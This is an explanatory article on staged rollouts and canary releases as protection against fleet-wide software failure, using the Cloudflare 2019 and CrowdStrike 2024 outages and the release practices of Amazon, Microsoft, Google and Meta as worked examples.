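# Staged rollouts and canary releases as protection against fleet-wide software failure

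## Why many copies of one program can fail at once

In a staged rollout, the operator sends a software change to a small share of machines, checks that they still work, and then sends it to larger and larger shares until every machine has it. The first group is called the canary, after the birds that coal miners took underground because bad air overcame a bird sooner than a person. Operators work this way because testing never fully reproduces real use, so some defects get through. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's engineering handbook, points out that releasing a change to every machine at once also spreads its defects to all of them.

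A fleet here means all the machines, installations or running copies that use the same software, such as the servers behind a website or every laptop with a certain security program. Faulty updates from the network company Cloudflare in 2019 and the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 each broke a fleet within minutes. Having thousands of machines did not protect either fleet, even though having more than one machine is the standard protection against breakdown.

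### Independent faults and shared faults

Redundancy means keeping more machines than the job needs, so that the rest can keep working when one fails. *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems*, an essay from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives the example of two servers that each have a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. The chance that both fail on the same day is 0.01% of 0.01%, or 0.000001%, but only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure on one server doesn't make a failure on the other more likely.

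In a fleet of 1,000 machines where each fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the rest, an average of one machine is down per day. No machine fails on about 37% of days (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.368). Ten or more fail on the same day about once in nine million days, or 25,000 years, so ten spare machines are enough in practice. The chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day is (1/1,000)^1,000, or 10^-3,000.

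If the same 1,000 machines instead share a single fault that stops them all on one day in 1,000, each machine is as reliable as before, and the average is still one failure per day. But all 1,000 failures now happen on the same day, about once every two years and nine months, with none on the other 999 days. Ten spares running the same program would not help, because they would stop too.

Real fleets have both independent and shared faults, and even a small proportion of shared faults can matter. If each machine fails on one day in 1,000, and 1% of those failures come from a cause common to all machines, the whole fleet goes down on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. Adding more machines does not reduce that rate.

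Two copies of one program failed together on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was its back-up. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the software in both units hit an error while converting a number. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, so both units stopped almost simultaneously, and the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. Neither unit had a physical fault, and the software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The Board blamed the shutdown rule on a culture of planning only for random hardware failures, for which switching to a back-up is a sensible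 response.

Decorrelation means making copies less likely to fail together, for example by writing the program several times. It helps, but less than the multiplication above would suggest. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write the same program many times from one specification, using different models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 versions that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. An experiment with 27 human programmers in 1986 gave a similar result. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, the one thing all the versions had in common. Even so, majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from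 387 to 131 per million inputs.

AWS notes that every server in a typical distributed system runs exactly the same software, with the same limits and the same ways of failing.

### The parts of a staged rollout

Suppose a railway wants to move its 10,000 ticket machines from version 7 of their program to version 8. It installs version 8 on 100 machines, later on 1,000, and finally on all of them. Each step is called a stage, though some companies say "wave" or "ring". Microsoft numbers its rings outward from Ring 0, the team that develops the service. The first 100 machines are the canary. Google calls the machines still on the old version the "control", because the useful measurement is a comparison of the two groups over the same period.

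The railway waits between stages so that the new version gets enough ordinary use for problems to appear. This wait is called the bake time. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices*, a guide for customers of its Azure cloud service, advises bake times of hours and days rather than minutes, increasing with each group to cover different time zones and patterns of use. During the bake time, the railway watches health signals, the measurements it uses to decide whether to continue the rollout. Crash rate and error rate are common signals. For ticket machines, the number of tickets sold would be another, since a machine with a frozen screen may report no errors.

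If monitoring shows a problem, the rollout system stops the release and can roll it back, which returns the affected machines to the previous version or setting. Rollback is simple when the change affected only the program, but harder when the new version has already rewritten stored data in a form the old version cannot read.

A feature flag is a switch that turns new code on or off separately from installing it. AWS's *Implement change* explains that an operator can install software with a feature off, turn the feature on later for some or all customers, and turn it off again without a rollback. Code may therefore first run months after it is installed. This gap between installing code and running it exists even where nobody deliberately added a flag.

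### Changing the program and changing what it reads

A ticket machine's behavior depends on its program and on the settings and data the program reads. Installing version 8 replaces the program. Sending out a new list of fares or lowering the limit for card payments changes what passengers see without changing the program. Changes of this second kind, which include flipping a feature flag, are called configuration changes.

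Configuration changes are more frequent than source code changes, at least at large internet companies. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021) reports that Facebook engineers committed thousands of configuration changes a day, far more than changes to source code. Configuration changes also cause nearly as many outages as new programs. In Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers a sample of thousands of the company's internal outage reviews from 2010 to 2017, new program releases triggered 37% of outages and configuration releases 31%. Changes in user behaviour came third with 9%, and hardware accounted for 2%. These figures are old and describe one company. The hardware share is presumably so low because redundancy absorbs most hardware failures before they become outages, which leaves largely the kinds of failure that redundancy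 does not absorb.

### Pushed, latent and mixed failures

A fault shared by every machine takes down the whole fleet only if something triggers it on all of them at about the same time. If the railway's program crashes whenever a passenger types an apostrophe, all 10,000 machines have the fault, but they crash and restart one at a time.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) distinguishes dormant faults, which produce no error, from active faults, which do. An input or a condition in the surroundings activates a dormant fault. For a fleet, the question is what activates the fault in many copies at the same time.

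In a **pushed failure**, the delivery of a change determines when the machines fail. Suppose version 8 of a railway's ticket machine software crashes as soon as it starts. The railway sends it to all 10,000 machines at 2 a.m., each machine installs it and restarts, and by 2:15 no machine in the country sells tickets.

A **latent defect** is a fault that does nothing until a particular condition, the trigger, occurs. Suppose version 8 looks up seasonal discounts by the number of the day in the year, in a table that ends at day 365. The railway installs it over six weeks one spring, and nothing goes wrong that year or the next. The following year is a leap year, and on 31 December, day 366, every machine looks for an entry that does not exist and crashes. Because their clocks agree, they all crash in the first minute of the day, even though the installation was spread over six weeks.

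Load can trigger simultaneous failures, just as dates can. AWS describes servers that failed when they ran out of file descriptors, the handles an operating system gives a program for its open files and connections. Load balancing spread traffic evenly across the servers, which is normally useful, but it also brought them all towards the limit together. Some triggers are combinations of conditions. Microsoft (2026) attributed the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 to a latent Windows defect and three operating conditions that coincided.

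In the **mixed case**, the railway installs a dormant fault gradually, and a later change sets it off everywhere. Say version 8 has room for 500 fares and crashes on a longer list. The current list has 430, so no machine crashes from this fault during the six-week rollout. In the autumn the pricing office adds some discount fares and sends every machine a new list of 512. All 10,000 machines crash when they read it, even though each fare on it is correct.

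In the mixed case, the fault was already present, as with a latent defect, and a delivery triggered it, as in a pushed failure. It deserves its own name because the change that triggers the failure may contain no mistake, so someone who inspects only the new fare list will approve it. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices*, an account of how the company releases changes to Azure, warns that every configuration change carries some risk of activating a latent code defect. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents and the responses to them, lists an outage in which the configuration was also faulty, and combined with an existing code defect to cause a memory leak.

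The engineer on duty usually asks first what changed, and the answer differs for the three kinds of failure. In a pushed failure, the software was updated, and the obvious remedy is to undo the update, if the machines still run well enough to accept an instruction. On the morning of day 366, nothing has changed, and going back to version 7 helps only if version 7 lacks the short table. In the mixed case, the fare list changed. Withdrawing it may get the machines working again, but the fault stays in version 8, and another long list could trigger it again.

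It is hard to establish how often faults appear soon after a change and how often they stay latent. Google's figures classify outages by trigger, so they count defective releases together with sound releases that exposed an old defect. A bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (Bunschoten, 2025), offers somewhat better evidence. Bunschoten examined 258 public Google incident reports and judged that 43 of 53 incidents from code defects, and 33 of 44 from configuration errors, came to light soon after their cause. The evidence is still weak, because Bunschoten labelled only 50 of the reports by hand, left the rest to an automatic classifier, and inferred the timing from phrases such as "due to a recent change". It suggests that most faults show themselves quickly, but the share that stay latent can't be calculated from it because some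 of the remaining reports gave no timing.

### AI model versions

An AI model version is a particular set of weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model responds. A company may offer a version under a fixed name or under a name that later points to newer weights. Because a large model is expensive to train but cheap to copy, a company typically uses identical copies of a few versions to serve many people and the products that other firms build on its model. Those copies are a fleet, like the ticket machines, and every copy of a version has the same flaws.

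In both kinds of fleet, a failure can begin when a change arrives, when a shared trigger occurs, or when a later change, which may itself be faultless, exposes the problem. The question is which of these failures a gradual release can catch before they reach everyone. Failures in AI models can also be harder to detect, because a bad answer, unlike a crashed ticket machine, may not show up in any health signal.

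## Two updates that broke a fleet within minutes: Cloudflare in 2019 and CrowdStrike in 2024

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike both protect customers against attackers, and both already released new versions of their programs in stages when an update broke their fleets. But the faulty updates contained instructions for recognising attacks, which each company sent to every machine at once so that customers would have them quickly. Both companies later published reports detailed enough to trace each failure from the first mistake to the repair, and to estimate how many machines would have failed if a canary had received the update first.

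### Cloudflare, 2 July 2019

When someone visits a website that uses Cloudflare, their request first reaches one of Cloudflare's servers, which were in more than 180 cities in 2019. A program called the web application firewall compares the request with a list of rules that describe known attacks. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, counted 476 change requests for these rules in 60 days, or about one every three hours.

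The new rule of 2 July was meant to detect cross-site scripting, an attack that inserts a malicious script into a web page. It contained a regular expression, a compact description of a pattern of text. The part that caused the trouble can be simplified to `.*.*=.*`. A dot stands for any character, and a star means "as many as possible, including none". The pattern therefore matches any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text. The second `.*` doesn't change which texts match, but it adds a lot of work.

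Suppose the firewall checks the text `x=x`. The first "anything" takes all three characters, which leaves nothing to match the equals sign. The firewall then backtracks by giving the last character to the second "anything". It tries other ways to split the characters between the two until one leaves the equals sign free.

In Graham-Cumming's count, matching `x=x` takes 23 steps. With twenty x's after the equals sign, it takes 555, so a text about seven times as long needs 24 times as many steps. A text of twenty x's with no equals sign takes 4,067 steps, because the firewall tries every way of dividing the text before it gives up. Adding just a semicolon to the end of the pattern raises the 555 steps to 5,353. Web requests are often hundreds of characters long, and Cloudflare's servers handle a great many of them, so the new rule used all the capacity of the processors that served web traffic.

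Cloudflare had tested the rule by sending a large collection of requests through the firewall and checking that it blocked the attacks and let the harmless requests pass. No test measured processor use, and the new rule didn't make the tests run noticeably longer. The firewall had once had a safeguard against regular expressions that used too much processor time, but Cloudflare's engineers had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use.

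The company also released the rule in "simulate" mode, in which the firewall checks real traffic against a rule and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. This protects visitors from a rule that matches the wrong requests. It did not prevent this failure because the firewall still had to evaluate the rule, and that evaluation used up the processors' capacity.

Cloudflare released its other software in stages over hours or days, starting at a site that only employees used. The written procedure for firewall rules allowed engineers to skip these stages and release a rule worldwide, so that rules could go out quickly, as in May 2019, when the company protected customers from a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. The rule of 2 July was not urgent, but the procedure allowed a global release for routine rules too. The engineers followed it correctly, with an approval,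 a passed test run and a written rollback plan.

An automatic process released the rule at 13:42 UTC. Quicksilver, the system that distributes such changes, usually reached every Cloudflare machine in the world in under 2.3 seconds. The first alert came three minutes after the release, and traffic fell by as much as 82%, according to Cloudflare's same-day post (2019). Some engineers suspected an attack. At 14:00 the team identified the firewall as the cause, and at 14:02 someone proposed switching it off worldwide. They didn't manage to do this until 14:07, partly because their own control panel depended on the network that had just failed. Traffic was back to normal by 14:09.

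The firewall itself stayed off until 14:52. Before turning it back on, the engineers tested the repair on part of the traffic in a single city, after moving paying customers elsewhere. They had not run a canary test like this for the original rule.

This was a pushed failure, although it also depended on a missing safeguard. Removing the safeguard had no visible effect for weeks, until a new rule made it necessary.

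### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Between versions, the company sent data files that told the installed sensor which suspicious behaviour to look for. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president of CrowdStrike, testified at a hearing on 24 September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 of these files a day, and that the faulty one went "to all customers in one session" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). CrowdStrike had not put the files through the stages it used for code, because it regarded them as configuration.

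The original mistake was in sensor version 7.11, which CrowdStrike released to customers on 28 February 2024. This version added a check for attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism that running programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definitions file declared 21 inputs for the new check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

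The mismatch was harmless as long as the sensor never read the 21st input. A data file lists what the sensor should match in each input, and an entry can be a wildcard, which accepts anything. The automated tests of the new check used 12 cases, all with a wildcard for the 21st input. The first four sets of instructions that CrowdStrike sent to customers, between 5 March and 24 April, also had a wildcard there and worked as intended.

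CrowdStrike also ran every data file through a program called the Content Validator before release. The validator relied on the definitions file, so it also checked files as if the sensor would supply 21 inputs. It could detect a data file that didn't match the definition, but it couldn't detect that the sensor supplied a different number of inputs.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a data file with two new sets of instructions, one of which gave a real criterion for the 21st input. The next time Windows notified the sensor of this kind of activity, the sensor tried to read a 21st memory address from its list of 20. It read the value that came next in memory and treated it as an address, but the address was invalid, so Windows crashed.

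The error crashed the whole computer, not just the sensor, because the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) points out that kernel code can't fail and restart like an ordinary program. Security companies accept this risk because kernel code can observe the whole system, starts early enough to catch attacks on the startup process, and is hard for an attacker to disable.

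CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. The file affected only Windows machines that had sensor version 7.11 or later and were online during that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were large for such a small share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres stopped working. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

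Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, because the file was still on their disks. Many crashed again after each restart, before they could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to connect the machine by cable before restarting it, because a cable connects faster than Wi-Fi and the machine might then download the corrected file in time. If that failed, someone had to go to the machine, start it in a limited mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key.

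CrowdStrike later offered a USB stick that removed the file automatically, and on 22 July it introduced a repair that didn't require anyone at the machine. More than 97% of its Windows sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. CrowdStrike had reverted the update in little more than an hour, but the fleet took ten days to recover. Cloudflare's servers recovered within two minutes of the shutdown command because they could still receive it.

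### Where the CrowdStrike fault lay

CrowdStrike's own accounts differ on whether the data file or the sensor was at fault. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024) seems to blame the file, since it describes one of the new configurations as containing an extra input for which the sensor had no defined action. But the file followed the definition, which called for 21 inputs, and CrowdStrike later changed the sensor to supply 21. The CrowdStrike root cause analysis also describes the sensor's faulty memory read as "latent".

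The technical evidence therefore fits the mixed case better, since a later delivery triggered a dormant fault in the sensor. The railway's list of 512 fares was a similar case, except that CrowdStrike's validator, which should have stopped the file, was also faulty.

Early adopters received the faulty code in sensor 7.11 before other customers did, but the staged release gave no warning because for 142 days no data file made any sensor read the 21st input. A longer bake time in February would not have exposed the fault, which could only appear when the file of 19 July arrived. CrowdStrike released that file without stages.

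### What a first stage of 1 percent would have changed

Suppose each company had sent its update to a random 1% of its machines and waited. Suppose also that every machine in this group that failed in the actual incident still failed, and that the company noticed and stopped the release within five minutes.

Cloudflare has not said how many machines it had, so the effect of a staged rollout can only be estimated as a percentage. Quicksilver distributed updates so fast that all of the first 1% of machines would have failed before anyone could react, while the other 99% kept working. If traffic was spread evenly and the affected machines lost 82% of theirs, the whole network would have lost about 0.8% of its traffic at the worst moment.

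Five minutes is a reasonable assumption for Cloudflare, since the first real alert came after three. But that alert came from an automatic test that checked the firewall from outside the network. If only 1% of machines had been broken, a test that reached a random server would have found a working one 99% of the time. Cloudflare would have had to monitor the canary separately to see its processor use close to 100% while the rest of the network looked normal.

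The same comparison would have shortened the search for the cause. When every server failed together, engineers needed 15 minutes after the first alert to identify the firewall as the cause. If only the servers with the new rule had failed, engineers would have suspected the rule immediately. The control panel would probably have kept working too.

The damage also depends on how long the company waits between stages. If Cloudflare had moved from 1% to 10% of its network after two minutes, that 10% would already have been down when the first alert came.

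If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of its fleet, about 85,000 machines would have crashed in that stage, or 1% of the 8.5 million that actually crashed. This assumes that every machine in the first stage received the file almost immediately. The estimate doesn't depend on the size of the whole fleet, which is not public.

If machines received the update at a steady rate over the 78 minutes, about 109,000 crashed each minute. At that rate, if CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of machines and stopped after five minutes, about 5,450 would have crashed. The real number would probably have been closer to 85,000, because computers already online tend to receive such files quickly.

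| | Machines crashed, steady delivery | Machines crashed, near-immediate delivery |
|---|---|---|
| No stages, stopped after 78 minutes (as happened) | 8.5 million | 8.5 million |
| No stages, stopped after 5 minutes | about 545,000 | about 8.5 million |
| First stage of 1%, stopped after 5 minutes | about 5,450 | about 85,000 |

The middle row shows that quick detection alone helps little. If the file reaches most machines in the first few minutes, even a company that reacts in five minutes is too late. A small first stage limits the damage however fast delivery is.

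CrowdStrike would also have had to monitor the canary separately from the fleet total. A crashed machine can't report the crash, so the company would see its sensor go silent. CrowdStrike reports that the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Losing an entire 1% stage could therefore have looked like normal variation in the fleet total, even though most of the canary's sensors would have disappeared.

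A first stage of 1% would still have left 85,000 machines to repair by hand, and it would have been larger than necessary. The fault crashed Windows machines so reliably that a few dozen of CrowdStrike's own computers would have revealed it. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that under the company's new process it would detect such a file internally, before any customer received it. That is plausible for both this fault and Cloudflare's, which were easy for a canary to catch because they struck soon after delivery and on nearly every machine that could be affected.

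### The staging each company promised

Graham-Cumming announced that Cloudflare would release firewall rules in stages, as it did its other software, but could still release a rule globally in response to an active attack. That policy would have required a staged release for the rule of 2 July.

Cloudflare also dealt with the fault itself. It restored the missing safeguard, checked all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules for similar patterns, and planned to switch to a regular expression engine with a guaranteed limit on running time. Cloudflare had promised staged rollouts only for firewall rules, and it had large outages in 2025 after other kinds of configuration changes.

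Five days after the outage, CrowdStrike promised staged releases for its data files. On 6 August, it reported in its root cause analysis that the new system was in place. Each new set of instructions must first pass a canary test and then moves through successively larger rings, with a bake time after each step. Customers also gained more control over when the files reach them.

The idea had been around for a long time. Swalwell reminded the hearing that the security company Symantec had crashed its customers' machines with a faulty update in 2007 and then started releasing updates incrementally. Cloudflare's report, which described how its security rules skipped the stages, had been public for five years.

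CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a newer distribution system that moves data files through the rings automatically, based on health signals. CrowdStrike also changed the sensor to detect when a machine keeps crashing and switch it to safe mode, without anyone visiting the machine. Automatic recovery is useful even with staged releases, because a bad update still crashes machines in the canary group.

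## How a staged rollout works

A staged rollout begins when the operator chooses which machines will run the new version first. That choice determines who is harmed if the version is faulty and how much the operator can learn from those machines.

### Choosing the canary

In 2019, Cloudflare started its ordinary releases at DOG, a site used only by employees. New code then went to PIG, short for guinea pig, which handled some traffic from non-paying customers. Next it went to three canary sites in different parts of the world, whose users included paying customers, and then to the rest of the network. Graham-Cumming wrote that Cloudflare often found problems at DOG before the code handled any customer traffic.

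Employees are convenient canaries, but they don't use a service quite as customers do. Microsoft uses two complete regions of its Azure cloud as canaries. They host some of Microsoft's own services, several from other companies, and a small set of customers who have accepted an invitation. The pilot phase follows. It is still small but includes more kinds of hardware, such as servers with graphics processors and several generations of ordinary processors, because a driver fault may affect only one kind.

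Amazon chooses the stages of a rollout by location and traffic. Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, described a typical sequence in a June 2020 article, which AWS (2021) attached to its comments to the US standards agency NIST. The change goes first to "one box", usually a single virtual machine, in a region that receives few requests. A quiet region limits the damage, but its customers may never use the broken code. The second stage is therefore a busy region, where customers are likely to use all of the new code. Later stages cover three regions, then up to twelve, then the rest, and each stage starts with one box of its own.

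Phone apps reach users through a store, so the store's rules shape the stages. According to *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), Apple's App Store offers a phased release that spreads an update over seven days on a fixed schedule, while Google Play gives the developer more freedom. The paper also proposes an algorithm that sets the size of each stage from the results of the previous ones. The developer decides in advance how much total harm is acceptable, and the algorithm limits the probability of exceeding that amount.

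### Real traffic and a control group

A canary is useful only if it does real work. On a website, a load balancer (a program that distributes requests among servers) can send the canary its usual share. Amazon's one box shares a load balancer with the other servers and typically serves at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone.

Some companies first test the new version on copies of real requests and discard its answers, so that no user sees a mistake. Meta does this before its production stages. Google warns that the copies can distort the measurements. If the old and new versions share a cache, for example, the copied requests make the cache look more effective than it is.

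Fleet-wide totals can hide a failing canary, as they might have at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. In Google's example, a canary that receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests produces an overall error rate of only 1%, which may look like noise.

The comparison should also cover the same period for both versions. Suppose the railway replaced version 7 with version 8 on every ticket machine on Sunday night and compared Monday's sales with Sunday's. Sales would differ because of Monday's commuters, even if version 8 had changed nothing. If 100 machines run version 8 on Monday while the others run version 7, both groups serve Monday's commuters, so the day of the week doesn't distort the comparison.

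The canary machines and the machines they are compared with can still differ for reasons unrelated to the change. In a large fleet, some machines run a different operating system kernel or are on an overloaded part of the network. Google suggests a larger canary as one remedy, because a few unusual machines then have less effect on the result.

A control group does not help when the canary damages something that both groups use. If version 8 overloads the central fare database, machines on version 7 slow down as well, and the two groups still look alike. Google's Canary Analysis Service tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy (*Canary Analysis*, 2018). Google's handbook therefore recommends absolute limits as well. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta uses fixed limits for gross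 failures, and comparisons for slow deterioration and for signals that rise and fall with traffic.

### Turning measurements into a score

Google advises using perhaps a dozen health signals at most, and preferring those that reflect trouble for users, such as failed requests and slow responses. It is wary of relying on processor use, which can rise without harming anyone, though Amazon and Meta do monitor it. Either kind of signal would have shown the problem with Cloudflare's 2019 rule, which overloaded servers and made them return errors to visitors.

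Kayenta, an open-source canary analysis program from Google and Netflix, reduces all the signals to one score from 0 to 100. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* describes it as an evolution of Netflix's internal system, and Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* sets out the calculation. (Spinnaker is the release software that Kayenta plugs into.)

For each signal, Kayenta compares a series of measurements from the canary with a series from the control. It uses the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the measurements together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The test works even if the data don't follow a bell curve. Kayenta also estimates the typical difference between the groups, with a 98% confidence interval. It flags the signal only if the whole interval lies further from zero than a quarter of the estimated difference. For example, if the canary's responses are an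 estimated 40 milliseconds slower, the whole interval must lie above 10 milliseconds. An interval of 15 to 65 would count as a real difference, but one of 5 to 75 would not. The team can also require a minimum change, such as a 20% increase, before a signal fails.

The team sorts its signals into groups, and each group's score is the percentage of its signals that passed. The final score is a weighted average of the group scores. Suppose errors count for half, and response time and spare capacity for a quarter each. If one of four error signals fails and everything else passes, the score is 0.5 × 75 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 87.5. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and a "marginal" mark of 75, so a canary scoring 87.5 is marginal and the team can choose to let it continue. A canary scoring below 75 fails.

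Two rules override the average. The score is set to zero if a signal the team has marked as critical has a bad enough result, or if half or more of the signals are missing data. The second rule matters because a crashed machine sends no data.

A passing score does not rule out a fault. In one of Spinnaker's examples, responses are 23% slower, which exceeds the team's 20% limit, but the canary passes because the measurements vary too much for the test to establish a difference. A small canary with a real fault can pass in the same way because it produces few measurements.

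### Waiting between stages

Amazon's typical schedule sets a minimum bake time of one hour for a one-box stage, 12 hours for the first region, and two to four hours for each later group of regions. The early waits are longer because less is known about the change at that point. The whole rollout takes four or five business days. The system may also wait for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function. It doesn't start rollouts at night or at weekends, and many teams also exclude Fridays, because engineers take longer to respond when they are off duty.

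Azure's waits are meant to include both the office workers who come online in the morning and the gamers who arrive in the evening.

Other companies move much faster. Meta's largest service runs on more than half a million machines and gets a new version every three hours, according to *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the company's deployment system. At that pace, a company cannot watch each canary for a day unless it runs several at once, which Google advises against because their effects can mix.

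The cost of moving on too early follows from a simple relation:

machines harmed = share of the fleet reached before detection × fleet size

Suppose the railway releases version 8 to its 10,000 ticket machines on this schedule, and each installation takes almost no time:

| Stage | Machines on version 8 | Starts at | Bake time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (1%) | hour 0 | 24 hours |
| 2 | 500 (5%) | hour 24 | 12 hours |
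| 3 | 2,500 (25%) | hour 36 | 12 hours |
| 4 | 10,000 (100%) | hour 48 | |

If version 8 crashes at startup and the railway notices within ten minutes, the fault reaches 1% of 10,000 machines, or 100. If the program slowly uses up memory and stops on the canary machines after 30 hours, 500 machines have the new version by then. If it takes 40 hours to stop, the fault reaches 2,500 machines, and if it takes 50 hours, the fault reaches all of them.

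These figures are upper limits for a slow fault. When the first 100 machines stop at hour 30, the other 400 have run version 8 for only six hours, and a prompt rollback would save them. If a fault does its damage as soon as it arrives, the relation gives the full number of machines damaged.

According to sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety* (2025), the workplace messaging company Slack aims to detect a problem before 10% of the fleet has the change, and to fix it within 10 minutes automatically or 20 minutes by hand. On the railway's schedule, a 10% limit would mean finding every fault before hour 36.

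### Promoting, halting and rolling back

At Amazon, usually nobody watches a rollout. Each team combines the alarms for all its services into one, because a change to one service can break another. If the combined alarm goes off during a rollout, the system rolls back the change and pages an engineer at the same time. The rollback is often under way before the engineer starts to investigate. While the alarm is on, the system blocks new rollouts unless a developer overrides the block to fix the problem.

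Meta's systems also mostly roll back automatically, though some pause and call an engineer. Pausing protects the machines that haven't received the change, but leaves the canary on the bad version until someone decides what to do.

The speed of a rollback depends on where the old version is. In a blue-green deployment, the operator runs the new version on a second set of machines and moves traffic across. To roll back, the operator just redirects the traffic to the first set. This method needs twice the hardware, and for Meta's largest service a simple version would require another 500,000 machines. Meta instead replaces the program on its existing machines in small batches. Amazon typically replaces at most a third of a service's machines in a region at once, so that the rest can carry the load. Some of its teams deploy to 5% of machines at a time but roll back 33% at a time.

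Grubic and colleagues report that 5.4% of Meta's deployments fail, mostly in the early stages with little or no effect on production. Developers later revert or patch 0.92% of the deployments that finish. Out of 10,000 deployments, that would be 540 failures and about 87 later repairs. This is good evidence that the checks stop many more bad releases than they let through, though it doesn't show how many of the 540 would have caused an outage. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* cites an estimate by Waze, the navigation app, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

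Automatic checks also stop good releases. Engineers who see many false alarms stop investigating them and may then ignore a real alarm. KL and colleagues report that Meta reduced the false positive rate of its health checks from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, partly by building a tool that replays a proposed check against 30 days of past measurements. The tool shows engineers which real incidents the check would have caught and how often it would have stopped a good release. Most teams never changed their default checks, and Meta found that improving those defaults did more good overall than helping individual teams write better checks.

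### Gandalf and its successors

A rollout is harder to judge when hundreds of others are under way. Around 2018, Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its server clusters received several changes in one day. When servers began to fail, engineers had to work out which change, if any, to stop. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built for this.

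Gandalf used past data to forecast how often each kind of fault should occur, and looked for large deviations. It then compared the time of each fault with the times at which changes had reached the same server. A fault counted as a vote against every change that had arrived before it and as a veto for every change that arrived after it, since a change can't cause a fault that precedes it. With P votes and B vetoes, the suspicion score was

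log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1))

For 40 votes and 3 vetoes, this is the logarithm of 9.5, which is clearly positive. For 40 votes and 30 vetoes, it is the logarithm of 11/31, which is negative because the fault was almost as common before the change. Gandalf added up the scores for four periods after the change, with weights of 8 for the first hour, 4 for the first day, 2 for the first three days and 1 for the whole time since. It dropped a suspect if too few of the failing servers had received the change. In a final step, it decided whether the damage was widespread enough to stop the rollout.

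Gandalf ran a fast analysis, which took about five minutes and used data from the hour before and after each deployment, and a slower one, which used 30 days of data. Most catastrophic problems in Azure appeared within an hour, but one update to a network program crashed servers between 24 and 72 hours after it arrived, because the update had missed one hardware revision. Gandalf still linked the crashes to that update while the update was in the canary stage.

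Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs customers' virtual machines, and 92.4% of its decisions to stop a rollout there were correct. Li and colleagues also report that it caught 100% of the bad rollouts, meaning that none caused a high-impact outage, so it could have missed smaller failures. For the services that manage the cloud, they report 39 alerts, two of them false, and two missed problems in more than 1,200 deployments. Gandalf therefore caught 37 of 39 real problems, or about 95%. They report a catch rate of 99.8%, which seems to be the share of all deployments without a missed problem.

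People could overrule Gandalf, and in one case they did so wrongly. Gandalf stopped an update in the canary regions because another component had started to fail. The team behind the update thought the failures were unrelated and had the release manager continue the rollout. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot regions, and the team then investigated and found that its update had caused the failures.

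*FIRE* (2026) groups Gandalf with Kayenta, Conveyor and Google's service, and notes that learned risk models increasingly inform the decision to promote a release. Meta is trying such a model on about 5% of its services. The model predicts each deployment's chance of failure from features such as the deployment's size and the recent history of its checks. Meta has not yet added the model to its service teams' tools.

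### How staged rollouts go wrong

A canary may lack the conditions that trigger a fault. One update to Azure's disk service passed all the early stages and failed in a region in southern France, where it exposed a compatibility bug in another component. Gandalf stopped the rollout there after it had affected three customer subscriptions. A canary that runs only at night can likewise miss faults that appear under heavy traffic.

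The health signal may also measure the wrong thing. In an example from Google, a canary runs for 30 minutes while the monitoring system counts errors over the past hour, so errors from before the release count against the new version. Other signals combine server faults with user mistakes. A "page not found" error may mean that the new version has lost a page, or that somebody has shared a misspelt link. Google suggests leaving such errors out of the comparison and testing separately that important pages still load.

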